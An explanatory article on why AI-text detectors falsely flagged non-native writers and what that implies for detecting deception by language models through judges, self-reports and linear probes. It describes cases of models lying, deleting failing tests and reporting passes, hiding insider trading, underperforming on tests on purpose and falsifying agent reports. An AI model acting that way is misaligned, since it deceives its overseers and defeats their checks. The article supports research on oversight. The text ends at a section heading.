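# What the failures of AI-text detectors teach about detecting deception by AI models

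## What are AI-text detectors and deception detectors, and how are they scored?

An AI-text detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a passage was written by a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Teachers, editors and website moderators use them to spot AI-written essays, papers and reviews. A deception detector is any method that scores whether a language model is deceiving someone. Its users are mostly AI developers and safety researchers, who worry that a model could hide what it has done from the people responsible for it.

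Text detectors came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They soon got a bad reputation because they flagged people who had written their own text, especially non-native English speakers, and missed machine text that someone had reworded. The best products have improved a great deal since then. Deception detectors are newer, and we don't yet know whether they will have the same problems. There is some reason to expect they will, because both kinds of detector score a piece of text or behaviour and flag it when the score passes a threshold that someone chose.

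### Three ways to detect machine-written text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The oldest detectors use those probabilities directly: *DetectGPT* (2023) describes averaging the log probability of a passage's tokens, and applying a cutoff, as the most common method that needs no training examples. The usual name for the quantity is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of $L$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$,

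$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short phrase the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The phrase's perplexity is then 4, which means the model's average uncertainty at each step was the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Language models write by picking tokens to which they assign high probability, so their text tends to have lower perplexity than human text. Perplexity can be measured with a different model from the one that wrote the text. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) used five small, old models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families, which give lower perplexity to the output of modern models than to human prose.

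But surprise depends on the subject as well as the writer. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector is given only the answer, and the subject is unexpected without the request. The passage's perplexity was well above the average for both human and machine text, so a simple perplexity detector would have classified it as human-written.

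Their remedy, a detector named Binoculars, compares probabilities across two similar models. It divides the log-perplexity of the passage under one model by a "cross-perplexity", which measures how surprising one model finds the other model's predictions at each position:

$$B = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}_{1}}{\log \mathrm{X\text{-}PPL}_{1,2}}, \qquad \log \mathrm{X\text{-}PPL}_{1,2} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{v} P_1(v \mid x_{<i})\,\log P_2(v \mid x_{<i}),$$

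where $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary and $x_{<i}$ is the text so far. A strange topic raises both halves of the fraction and mostly cancels out. What remains is whether the words are more surprising than a machine's own choices would have been at that point. The capybara passage scored 0.73, under the cutoff of 0.901, and so Binoculars correctly called it machine-written. *DetectGPT* makes a different comparison: it uses another model to alter the passage slightly, many times over, and checks whether the original is more probable than its altered neighbours, as machine text tends to be. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, put both methods in one "zero-shot" family, since neither learns from labelled examples.

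To build a trained classifier, a developer collects texts by people and texts by models and trains a neural network to tell the two apart. OpenAI released one on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes a language model trained further on pairs of human and machine texts about the same topic. On a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. OpenAI called it very unreliable below 1,000 characters, recommended it for English only, and warned against using it as the main basis for a decision. OpenAI also pointed out that no such method can classify some texts, such as a list of the first 1,000 primes, which is the same whoever writes it. The company withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

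Those figures are out of date. Later developers trained their detectors on far more data and chose it more carefully. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, start from about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. They run a half-trained classifier over this pool to find hard negatives, which are human texts that it wrongly flags as AI-written. They add each one to the training set together with an AI-written "mirror" on the same subject, then resume training.

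### What a deception detector looks for

An AI-text detector classifies a text by whether a person or an AI wrote it. Deception is harder to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, there is no universally accepted definition of lying. Dictionary definitions usually require an intention to deceive, but AI researchers often drop that requirement. Here, a lie is a statement that a model makes while believing it to be false.

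Suppose a coding assistant finishes a job with two of its forty tests failing. If it misreads the log and reports that all forty passed, it has made an error. If it has registered the two failures and still reports forty passes, it has lied. If it deletes the two failing tests and reports that every remaining test passes, its report is true but misleading. If, over several rounds of review, it fits each report to what the reviewer is likely to check so that the reviewer will approve the release, that is strategic deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome.

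Strategic deception and lying overlap, but strategic deception can rely entirely on misleading truths, and a lie can be told without a strategy. Smith and colleagues compare a poker player who bluffs with a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice. The player acts on a belief about how the opponent will react, and would play differently if that belief changed. The model may simply have learned to respond to the name, without representing Alice's beliefs at all.

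Detectors differ in which of these they are meant to catch. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) covers only "knowing falsehoods" and leaves out misleading truths and deceptive intent. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) also defines a lie as a false statement that the model knows to be false, but its judge's rubric includes omissions and technically true but misleading information. In the example of the deleted tests, a detector built to the rubric should therefore flag the model's response, while one built to the narrow definition should not. A detector's score is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

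### Three ways to detect deception

One method is to have a second model judge the transcript. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, showed GPT-5.5 Pro the whole conversation, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They removed the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of a conversation, so that the judge could not read an order to lie. The judge rated its confidence that the model had lied from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counted as a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues show their judge only what the model did, and not its reasoning, because they think future models may not reason in a form that anyone can monitor.

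Researchers can also question the model itself. Hopkins and colleagues ask "Did you lie?" and offer two answers, yes and no. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a "confession" question about whether the model's last response contained anything inaccurate or biased. A denial is still informative because the model also assigns some probability to the admission. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore compute a self-report score by subtracting the log-probability of the denial from that of the admission. Cooney and colleagues also rebuilt an older method, introduced by Pacchiardi and colleagues in 2023. The model answers 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the conversation, and a small classifier looks for a pattern in the answers associated with having just lied.

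The remaining family of detectors uses a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while it reads or writes. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe and often linear, on these activations. Probing requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems. But it takes little extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway, and it might in principle catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text.

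Some detectors combine these families. For the Did-You-Lie probe, Cooney and colleagues ask the model whether it lied and then read its activations at the answer. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses a variant in which the researchers fill in the answer "No" for the model and probe how the model processes it.

### How to train a linear probe

In February 2025, the evaluation group Apollo Research published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, which describes a probe that much later work takes as its starting point. Apollo trained the probe on simple data with a standard statistical method and tested it on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Other groups have since rebuilt the probe and described the steps in more detail.

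To make training examples for the probe, the researchers take true factual statements, such as "The Danube flows into the Black Sea", and present each one twice as the model's own words, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The statement stays the same, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction. But the instruction also changes other things, such as whether the statement obeys it. Such a feature is a confound, meaning that it accompanies deception in the training data and the probe may learn it instead of deception. The examples are also off-policy, meaning that the model under test did not produce them.

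Next the researchers run the model on every example. At each token, each layer of the model produces a vector $h$ of several thousand numbers, called activations. The researchers store the activations from one layer, usually near the middle. They also choose which tokens to use, and the rebuilt versions differ in this choice. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses every token of the statement except the last five. Cooney and colleagues cut the last five words and train on the final five tokens of what is left.

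Then comes the fitting. Logistic regression searches for a vector $w$ and a number $b$ such that

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

comes out near 1 for the dishonest examples and near 0 for the honest ones. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and $w \cdot h$ measures how far a given activation lies along it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* also includes a cruder version with no fitting at all, which takes the average deceptive vector and subtracts the average honest one.

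The probe scores each token in a new response. Cooney and colleagues average the scores of the answer's tokens, excluding the reasoning. If an answer's four tokens score 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2, the response scores 0.35. Averaging makes the score less sensitive to any one token, but it can also hide a false clause in a long and otherwise true reply. Apollo Research says a common failure of its probes is that the token scores look reasonable but the mean is wrong.

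The last step is to set the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a response. Researchers run the probe on ordinary replies that have nothing to do with deception, often from a public collection called Alpaca, and set the threshold so that 1% of those replies exceed it. Cooney and colleagues found that Apollo Research's released code used the top 1% of individual tokens, pooled over all the replies, instead of the top 1% of replies, as the method was described. Setting the threshold as described lowered a headline result, the share of deceptive responses that the probe caught on one test set, from 96% to 73.2%.

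Probes based on this recipe vary widely in scale. von Klinski and colleagues tested one built from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", using the difference between the activations for "yes" and for "no". Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs on up to about 153,000 transcripts, and their largest design replaces the linear probe with a small neural network that takes input from many tokens and six layers at once.

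### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive. These counts are invented:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 cases, of which 100 are guilty, and flags 80 of the guilty cases and 45 of the innocent ones. The true positive rate (TPR), which some papers call recall, is the share of guilty cases it flags, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of innocent cases it flags, or 5%. OpenAI's 2023 figures were a TPR of 26% and an FPR of 9%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are guilty, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are guilty, which is 10% in this example. The TPR and FPR are each calculated within one group, so neither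 changes merely because deception becomes rarer.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the TPR against the FPR at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) describes the AUROC as the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

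Because AUROC is an average, two detectors that make different errors can have the same score. For example, detector A might score 60% of deceptive responses above every honest one and scatter the other 40% at random among the honest scores. Given a random pair of one deceptive and one honest response, it would always rank the deceptive one higher if it came from the 60%, and would do so half the time otherwise, so its AUROC would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Detector B might score 60% of honest responses below every deceptive one and mix the other 40% at random with the deceptive ones. Its AUROC would also be 0.8, by the same calculation.

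If each threshold is set so that 1% of honest responses raise an alarm, detector A still catches its 60% of deceptive responses, plus 1% of the rest, for a total of 60.4%. Detector B cannot distinguish 40% of the honest responses from the deceptive ones, and all its false alarms come from that group. Those false alarms make up a fortieth of the group, so detector B also catches a fortieth of the deceptive responses, or 2.5%.

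| | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 40% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.80 | 60.4% | 76% |
| Detector B | 0.80 | 2.5% | 100% |

Detector B is good at clearing responses but nearly useless for accusing anyone. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (2023) made the same argument about text detectors, using a similar pair of detectors, and urged researchers to report the TPR at a low FPR. Antivirus makers already judged their products that way, according to *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023). The problem also affects real text detectors. Hans and colleagues found that, once the FPR is below 1%, the detectors' AUROC often has no correlation with the share of machine text they catch.

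Many papers on text detection now fix the FPR in advance, but at different levels. *DetectAnyLLM* (2025) uses 5%, Emi and Spero use 1%, *SnapJudge* (2026) uses 0.1% and Hans and colleagues use 0.01%. You can't infer much about a detector's TPR at one of these settings from its TPR at another. Strict settings also need large test sets. With the 900 honest responses above, an FPR of 1% means nine false alarms and 0.1% means less than one.

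Deception researchers rely more on measures that don't give such a figure. Hopkins and colleagues report AUROC because a badly placed threshold can make a good ranking look poor. Cooney and colleagues mainly report balanced accuracy, the mean of the TPR and the share of innocent cases not flagged. For the table of 1,000 responses, balanced accuracy is 87.5%. Both measures are sensible for comparing methods in a laboratory, but someone who has to act on an alarm needs the two error rates at the threshold in use.

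### The two tasks side by side

Both kinds of detector are scored with the same arithmetic, but in different circumstances. The biggest difference is how evaluators learn the right answer. Park and colleagues could treat academic manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 as human-written because they predated the spread of ChatGPT, but the date of a transcript doesn't show whether a model was being honest.

| | AI-text detector | Deception detector |
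|---|---|---|
| What is flagged | A passage that a language model probably wrote | A statement or action by which a model is probably deceiving someone |
| Who is harmed by a false alarm | The person who wrote the passage, such as a student or a job applicant | Mainly developers and users, who lose reviewers' time and sound work |
| Who might evade | The person who submits the text, by editing or rewording it | The model itself, or a training process that rewards it for passing the detector |
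| How the truth is known | From the text's origin: human text from before ChatGPT, machine text that the testers generated | By inference about what the model believes, from its context, its answers to neutral questions or its training |

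## Why did text detectors flag non-native writers, and what reduced the error?

AI-text detectors owe much of their reputation for unfairness to one small experiment. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven widely used detectors on two sets of human-written essays. One set held 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The other held 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.19% of the American essays.

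Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. If the detectors had erred independently, they would all have agreed on about three essays at most, so something in those 18 must have caused all seven to flag them. Liang and colleagues found that the 18 had significantly lower perplexity, meaning more predictable wording, than the other TOEFL essays.

### Why simple English looks machine-written

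People learning a language know fewer words and tend to choose common ones. Language models assign high probability to common words, so a learner's essay can have the same low perplexity as a machine's, but for different reasons.

*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) measured this effect on the same two sets of essays, using a newer model than the 2023 detectors did. The average log-perplexity was 2.5 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones, or perplexities of about 12 and 20. A detector that flagged everything below 15 would therefore flag the typical TOEFL essay and pass the typical American one. The two groups overlap a good deal, though, so it would also pass many TOEFL essays and flag many American ones.

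This correlation could have other causes, so Liang and colleagues changed the essays' wording and reran the detectors. They first asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, the mean false positive rate fell from 61.22% to 11.77%, and only one essay was still flagged by all seven detectors. They then asked ChatGPT to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them. Perplexity fell, and the detectors flagged 56.65% of those essays, up from 5.19%.

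Emi (2025), in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, objects that an essay is no longer plainly human once a chatbot has reworded it. Emi works for Pangram Labs, which sells a detector, but the objection is fair in that the figures for the reworded essays aren't really false positive rates. It doesn't undo the result, however, because ChatGPT reworded both sets of essays, and flags became rarer in one and far more common in the other. Machine rewording alone can't explain that difference, but the change in vocabulary can. The result also put non-native writers in the absurd position of being less likely to be falsely accused of using AI if they had a chatbot reword their essays.

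Liang and colleagues also found some evidence outside exams, in the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before the release of ChatGPT. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity than the others, though the difference was only just statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.035).

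The study's weak point is that the two groups of essay writers differed in age, country and assigned task as well as in first language, and any of these differences could affect a detector's results. The researchers called it a pilot study and noted that most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already an old model.

### Czech essays are a counterexample

If a small vocabulary were the whole explanation, non-native writing should be more predictable in every language. Al Ali and colleagues checked this in Czech. They compared 450 essays by people who had studied Czech for at least two years with 450 essays by native schoolchildren, chosen to match in file size. They also compared two small groups of 29 essays each, by proficient non-native writers and by native pupils aged 16 to 18. These are the average log-perplexities, where a higher number means less predictable text:

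| Essays | Non-native writers | Native writers |
|---|---|---|
| Czech, learners and schoolchildren | 3.48 | 3.19 |
| Czech, proficient writers and older pupils | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| English, TOEFL and US eighth grade | 2.50 | 2.99 |

In Czech, the learners' essays were less predictable than the native speakers', though the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant. Al Ali and colleagues attribute this to grammar and spelling errors. A model assigns a low probability to a misspelt word or a wrong ending, so every error raises perplexity, while a limited vocabulary lowers it. Czech has more complex word endings than English, which gives learners more chances to make errors, and the effect of these errors outweighed that of the limited vocabulary. The proficient writers' essays were more predictable than those of ordinary learners, which fits this explanation.

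The same researchers then tested three Czech detectors for bias. The first, which they built themselves, used word frequencies. It flagged 8.7% of the learners' essays and 6.2% of the native pupils' essays, a difference that could easily be chance. The second, a neural classifier they also built, at first seemed biased, flagging 47.6% of the learners' essays and 28.4% of the native ones. But the native essays contained a non-breaking space, which looks like an ordinary space and appeared in none of the other datasets. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary space, the rate for native pupils rose to 57.6%, higher than the learners' rate. The classifier had apparently learned to treat rare characters as a sign of human writing. After the researchers added random noise to the training texts to reduce this reliance, the rates were 32.6% for learners and 37.7% for native pupils.

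The apparent bias against non-native writers came from a quirk of the test data, though a less careful team would have published it as a finding. Neither of these detectors was good enough to use, so their results are weak evidence about real products. The third detector, a commercial product called Plagramme, flagged 2% of the learners' essays and 1% of the native speakers' essays on samples of up to 100 essays. Al Ali and colleagues conclude that there was no systematic bias in Czech, but with samples that small they could have missed a real gap of a few percentage points.

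### The same manuscript before and after editing

Groups of writers can differ in more than their native language, so Park and colleagues compared each document with an edited version of itself. They used 135,389 documents that non-native writers sent to Wordvice, an English editing company, between 2018 and 2025, along with the versions that native-speaking editors returned. Within each pair, only the language changed, while the writer and content stayed the same. Company policy allowed AI grammar checkers but prohibited AI rewriting. One of the three authors works for Wordvice.

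The most striking result, that the 13 detectors had false positive rates from 0% to 100% on documents from before ChatGPT, is also the least reliable. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the threshold for all of them. For the simplest method, average log-likelihood, their formula flags any text with a perplexity below about 148. The English essays that Al Ali and colleagues measured had typical perplexities of 12 and 20. The models differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but almost any fluent English would fall below 148. The formula for Binoculars also seems to be reversed as printed, because it gives a higher AI score to a higher ratio, while in the original method a low ratio indicates machine text. The extremes of the range therefore reflect the choice of formula at least as much as the detectors.

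Comparing scores before and after editing is more informative, because the direction in which a score moves doesn't depend on the threshold. Among the 104,752 documents from before ChatGPT, editing reduced the FPR of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 21.9% to 8.9%. The same edits raised the FPR of two detectors that rely on a language model's probabilities: Fast-DetectGPT went from 24.7% to 30.1%, and LastDE+ from 19.5% to 26.4%. Heavier editing generally produced larger shifts. For example, MAGE's score fell by an average of 0.032 in the least edited fifth of the documents and 0.214 in the most edited fifth. The shifts were large enough to matter in practice for seven of the 13 detectors.

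The rise in the probability-based scores fits the Czech results. Editors correct errors and smooth out odd phrasing, which makes a text more predictable. ChatGPT had the opposite effect on the TOEFL essays because the researchers had asked it for richer vocabulary. Improving the English can therefore raise or lower perplexity, depending on what was wrong with it. The explanation for the fall in MAGE's scores is less certain. Park and colleagues suggest that trained classifiers rely on higher-level patterns, but their evidence is only correlational.

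Paying for editing before submitting a paper may therefore raise or lower a researcher's risk of a false alarm, depending on which detector the journal uses. The study can't show whether non-native writers fare worse than native ones, since it includes no manuscripts by native writers. It also left out commercial detectors.

### Other writers at risk

Learners of English are not the only people whose writing differs from what a detector's developers had in mind. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, built a benchmark of about 208,000 pairs of human and AI texts, covering 41 groups of writers and types of writing. The authors work for Superhuman, the company behind the writing assistant Grammarly. They ran four openly available detectors at their default thresholds and reported the share of human texts that each detector correctly recognised. Subtracting that share from 100% gives the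 FPR:

| Human texts | Desklib | E5-small | RADAR | ZipPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays by English learners | 23% | 80% | 37% | 83% |
| School essays by other pupils | 15% | 76% | 35% | 77% |
| African American Vernacular English | 80% | 29% | 48% | 2% |
| Singaporean English | 74% | 65% | 75% | 2% |
| Standard American English | 65% | 3% | 28% | 1% |

The first two rows give a better comparison than the 2023 experiment because both groups of pupils wrote persuasive essays for the same collection of standardised tests. All four detectors flagged English learners more often, but only by two to eight percentage points, compared with 56 in the 2023 experiment. This suggests that being a non-native writer, on its own, raises the chance of being flagged by less than the 2023 figure implies. It doesn't prove that the earlier gap was mostly due to age or exam format, because the detectors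 differ. E5-small's small gap isn't reassuring, since it is a bad detector for school essays in general.

The dialect rows are harder to interpret because the samples come from social media and text messages, and detectors are unreliable on very short texts. Three of the detectors flagged African American and Singaporean English more often than standard American English, and the difference was very large for E5-small. ZipPy, which tests how well a text compresses alongside AI-written samples, flagged most of the school essays and almost none of the short messages, so length evidently mattered more than dialect for ZipPy.

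For most of the detectors, differences between boys and girls were small, as were most differences between racial groups. Desklib's largest racial gap was between white pupils, with a false positive rate of 14%, and American Indian and Alaskan Native pupils, with 35%, but the latter group had only 184 texts.

### How developers reduced the error

OpenAI matched the topics of human and machine texts for its 2023 classifier but still got many false alarms. Pangram's training method, which Emi and Spero describe, combines closer matching with a systematic search for false alarms.

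The developers started with a pool of 28 million human-written documents of many kinds. About 165,000 of them, or 0.6%, were by learners of English.

For each human text in the training set, the developers had a language model write a counterpart of the same topic and length. For a restaurant review, the prompt included the business's name, the star rating and the word count. For an essay, the model proposed a title for the original, then wrote a new essay with that title. Some prompts also included the opening sentences, which pushed the model towards the original writer's style. The developers removed giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay", because a classifier would otherwise learn to look for little else. Emi adds that in some later prompts they asked for text in the style of a non-native speaker.

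Matching works because it makes the unwanted features useless. Let $f$ be some feature, such as a topic or a plain vocabulary. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid f)}{P(\text{human} \mid f)} = \frac{P(f \mid \text{AI})}{P(f \mid \text{human})} \times \frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{human})}.$$

If the training set contains equal numbers of human and AI texts, and $f$ is equally common in both, then the ratio is 1 and $f$ alone is no evidence of who wrote the text. A classifier that flagged plain vocabulary would be wrong as often as it was right, so training would make it rely on other evidence. But developers can only match the features they think of.

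The developers then trained a first classifier, whose performance levelled off at around 40,000 examples of each type of text. Even with a million examples in total, its accuracy stayed below 98%. According to Emi and Spero, this is because most texts are easy to classify, and once the classifier gets them right, it learns almost nothing from more of them.

So they turned to hard negative mining. For each type of text, they selected up to 10,000 human-written texts that the classifier had wrongly flagged as AI-written, added them and their AI-written counterparts to the training set, and retrained the classifier. They repeated this until it stopped improving. The search makes up for some of what the matching missed, because it finds the texts that fool the classifier without anyone having to guess why they do.

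The machine-written counterparts matter in this step too. If the developers had added 10,000 plainly written human essays and no machine ones, the classifier could have learned that plain essays are always human. A student could then have evaded it by asking a chatbot for plain English. Pairing each human essay with a plain machine essay forces the classifier to learn a difference other than plainness.

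Emi and Spero tested the detector on about 4 million human texts that they had kept out of the search. The overall false positive rate on these texts fell from 2.29% before the search to 0.02% after it, and the rate for learners of English fell from 1.44% to 0.01%. These are the company's own figures, and the texts come from the same sources as the training pool, which makes the test easier than one on unfamiliar writing.

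Before the search began, the classifier flagged learners 1.44% of the time, less often than the average writer in the pool, although about twice as often as students in general (0.75%). So a classifier trained on data that included learners' writing and matched machine texts had already achieved most of the drop from 61%. Emi cites similar evidence from a 2024 study, in which researchers at the testing organisation ETS trained simple detectors on essays from a graduate admissions test, with non-native writers well represented, and found no bias against them.

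### How low is the error now?

Most of the current figures come from the companies that sell the detectors. In April 2025 Emi reported that Pangram had flagged 8 of 25,021 texts by non-native writers, or 0.032%, and described this as "not significantly higher" than the product's general rate of 0.01%. The difference is statistically significant, because a rate of 0.01% would produce two or three flags in a sample that size, and eight or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But both rates, one false alarm in about 3,100 texts and one in 10,000, are far below the 2023 results.

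*Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the company's documentation for a May 2026 update, says that the update reduced false positives on non-native English. It gives a rate for only one non-native test set, the original 91 TOEFL essays, none of which Pangram flagged. A sample of 91 can't establish a very low rate, since a detector with a true false positive rate of 3% would flag none of them about one time in 16. The essays have also been public since 2023, and Masrour and colleagues warn that developers can easily train on a public benchmark.

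The company behind Pangram 4, released in July 2026, claims the detector raises one false alarm in about 24,000 documents, The Decoder reported. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, that figure comes from a million samples of general English web text, so it doesn't measure the error rate on non-native writing.

Other companies also report low false positive rates. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, whose software many universities use, responded to the 2023 study by saying its detector treated native and non-native writers significantly differently only on texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. Emi gives Turnitin's published rates for longer texts as 1.4% for non-native writers and 1.3% for native ones. GPTZero reports a rate of 1.1% on the TOEFL essays, but it labeled another 6.6% "possible AI content". Copyleaks claims a rate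 below 1% in *AI Detector Accuracy for Non-Native English Content*.

Independent tests on non-native English are much scarcer. Al Ali and colleagues tested Plagramme on the essays from the 2023 study. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23.1%) and none of the American ones. That rate is less than half the 2023 average, but it would still be unacceptable in a classroom. Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with perplexity, so perplexity doesn't explain the remaining gap, and nobody knows what does. The cause could be the exam format or phrases that candidates memorize. Plagramme's results also can't be assumed to hold for Pangram or GPTZero, because commercial detectors differ so much.

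The leading products have done better in independent tests on other human writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports low FPRs for both Pangram and GPTZero when only a verdict of "AI" counts as a flag. If "mixed" and less confident verdicts also count, GPTZero's rate rises about tenfold. In a smaller test, described by a university teacher in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, Pangram rated all 278 student responses from before ChatGPT as human. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), the newest version tested, Pangram 4.1, had an FPR of 0.00%. These results make a return to the error rates of 2023 unlikely, but they are averages over everyone in the sample and could easily hide a somewhat higher rate for non-native writers.

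In 2023, having ChatGPT rewrite their text protected non-native writers from being flagged. Many now use a chatbot to correct their English, and even these much lighter edits can get them flagged. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a test on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which were certainly written by humans. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals, but after an AI model lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%.

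Whether such a flag counts as an error depends on what the detector's user wants to know. A model did write some of the words. The test counted any score of 0.5 or more as a flag, and Pangram's May 2026 documentation labels scores between 0.5 and 0.75 "moderately AI-assisted", so a flag can correctly indicate AI assistance. But a journal editor who permits language correction and forbids AI-written research would be wrong to treat the flag as evidence of misconduct.

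### How an average hides the people who bear the errors

The 2023 detectors responded to a confound. Predictable wording usually accompanied machine authorship, and nobody had checked what would happen to people who write predictably. An ordinary evaluation could easily have missed the problem. Imagine 1,000 honest essays, of which non-native writers wrote 50, and apply the error rates from the 2023 experiment:

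| | Essays | FPR | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native writers | 950 | 5.19% | 49 |
| Non-native writers | 50 | 61.22% | 31 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 8.0% | 80 |

The overall false positive rate is 8%, slightly better than the 9% that OpenAI published for its own classifier. A school that saw only this number would not know that non-native writers, who wrote 5% of the essays, received almost 40% of the false accusations. Testing a million essays with the same mix of writers would still give 8%. Finding the problem requires calculating the rate separately for each group, and someone first has to suspect which groups to separate.

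A low average error rate can also hide uneven errors, though these do less harm. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram's false positive rate was 0.49% for poetry and 0.02% for academic writing in English. A human-written poem was therefore about 25 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a human-written academic text in English, although this happened to only about one poem in 200.

Hard negative mining reduces the need to guess in advance which groups the detector will wrongly flag, because the search finds whichever texts it gets wrong. But the method requires a large pool of cases known to be innocent, so that developers can treat every flag as a mistake without investigating it. For text detection, the millions of documents written before ChatGPT provide such a pool.

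## Which honest outputs do deception detectors flag?

Deception researchers have no such pool. The nearest thing is ordinary chat, in which a model answers everyday requests and has no obvious reason to deceive. Those replies are plentiful and mostly honest, but few resemble deception, so a detector can pass nearly all of them and still make many mistakes on other outputs. The counterpart of a non-native writer's text is an honest reply that shares some feature with the deceptive training examples, such as a short story, an account of someone else's lie, or a correct answer that breaks an instruction.

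### Why ordinary chat is an easy test

Apollo Research trained its probe on true statements paired with instructions to be honest or dishonest. It then tested the probe on replies that Llama-3.3-70B wrote itself, in scenarios closer to what worries developers. The model concealed insider trading in some scenarios, and in others it deliberately did badly on a test of its abilities or played a character who had something to gain from lying.

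The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. When Apollo set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies. A correction by Cooney and colleagues later lowered the figure for the role-playing scenarios to 73.2%.

These two results rely on different honest replies. The AUROC compares deceptive replies with honest ones from the same kind of scenario, while the 1% refers to ordinary chat. Neither number gives the share of honest scenario replies that exceed the threshold, and that share could be large. Take a detector with these invented scores and a threshold of 0.3:

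| Reply | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | About 0.1 | About 1% of the time |
| Honest reply in a deception scenario | About 0.5 | Always |
| Deceptive reply in the same scenario | About 0.8 | Always |

Every deceptive reply scores higher than every honest one, so the AUROC within the scenario is 1. The detector flags all the deceptive replies and almost no ordinary chat, but it also flags every honest reply in the scenario.

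Apollo saw signs of this problem in its own probe, which scored honest replies in the deception scenarios far higher than ordinary chat. Apollo concluded that the probe may partly detect text about deception rather than deception itself. For example, it gave high scores to honest confessions of earlier deception. It also flagged a plainly honest reply for no reason Apollo could identify.

A second probe, which Apollo trained on role-playing examples, had the opposite weakness. It separated honest from deceptive replies well within the scenarios but could not tell deceptive replies from ordinary chat. A detector therefore needs testing on both honest replies within the scenarios and ordinary chat. Apollo also asked GPT-4o to judge from the transcripts whether Llama had been deceptive. GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes, though Apollo had put more work into improving the probes.

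Raising the threshold would flag fewer of the difficult honest replies, but the detector can then miss much more deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that detects falsified reports by AI agents, with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the falsified cases when its threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

### Fiction, code and the word "no"

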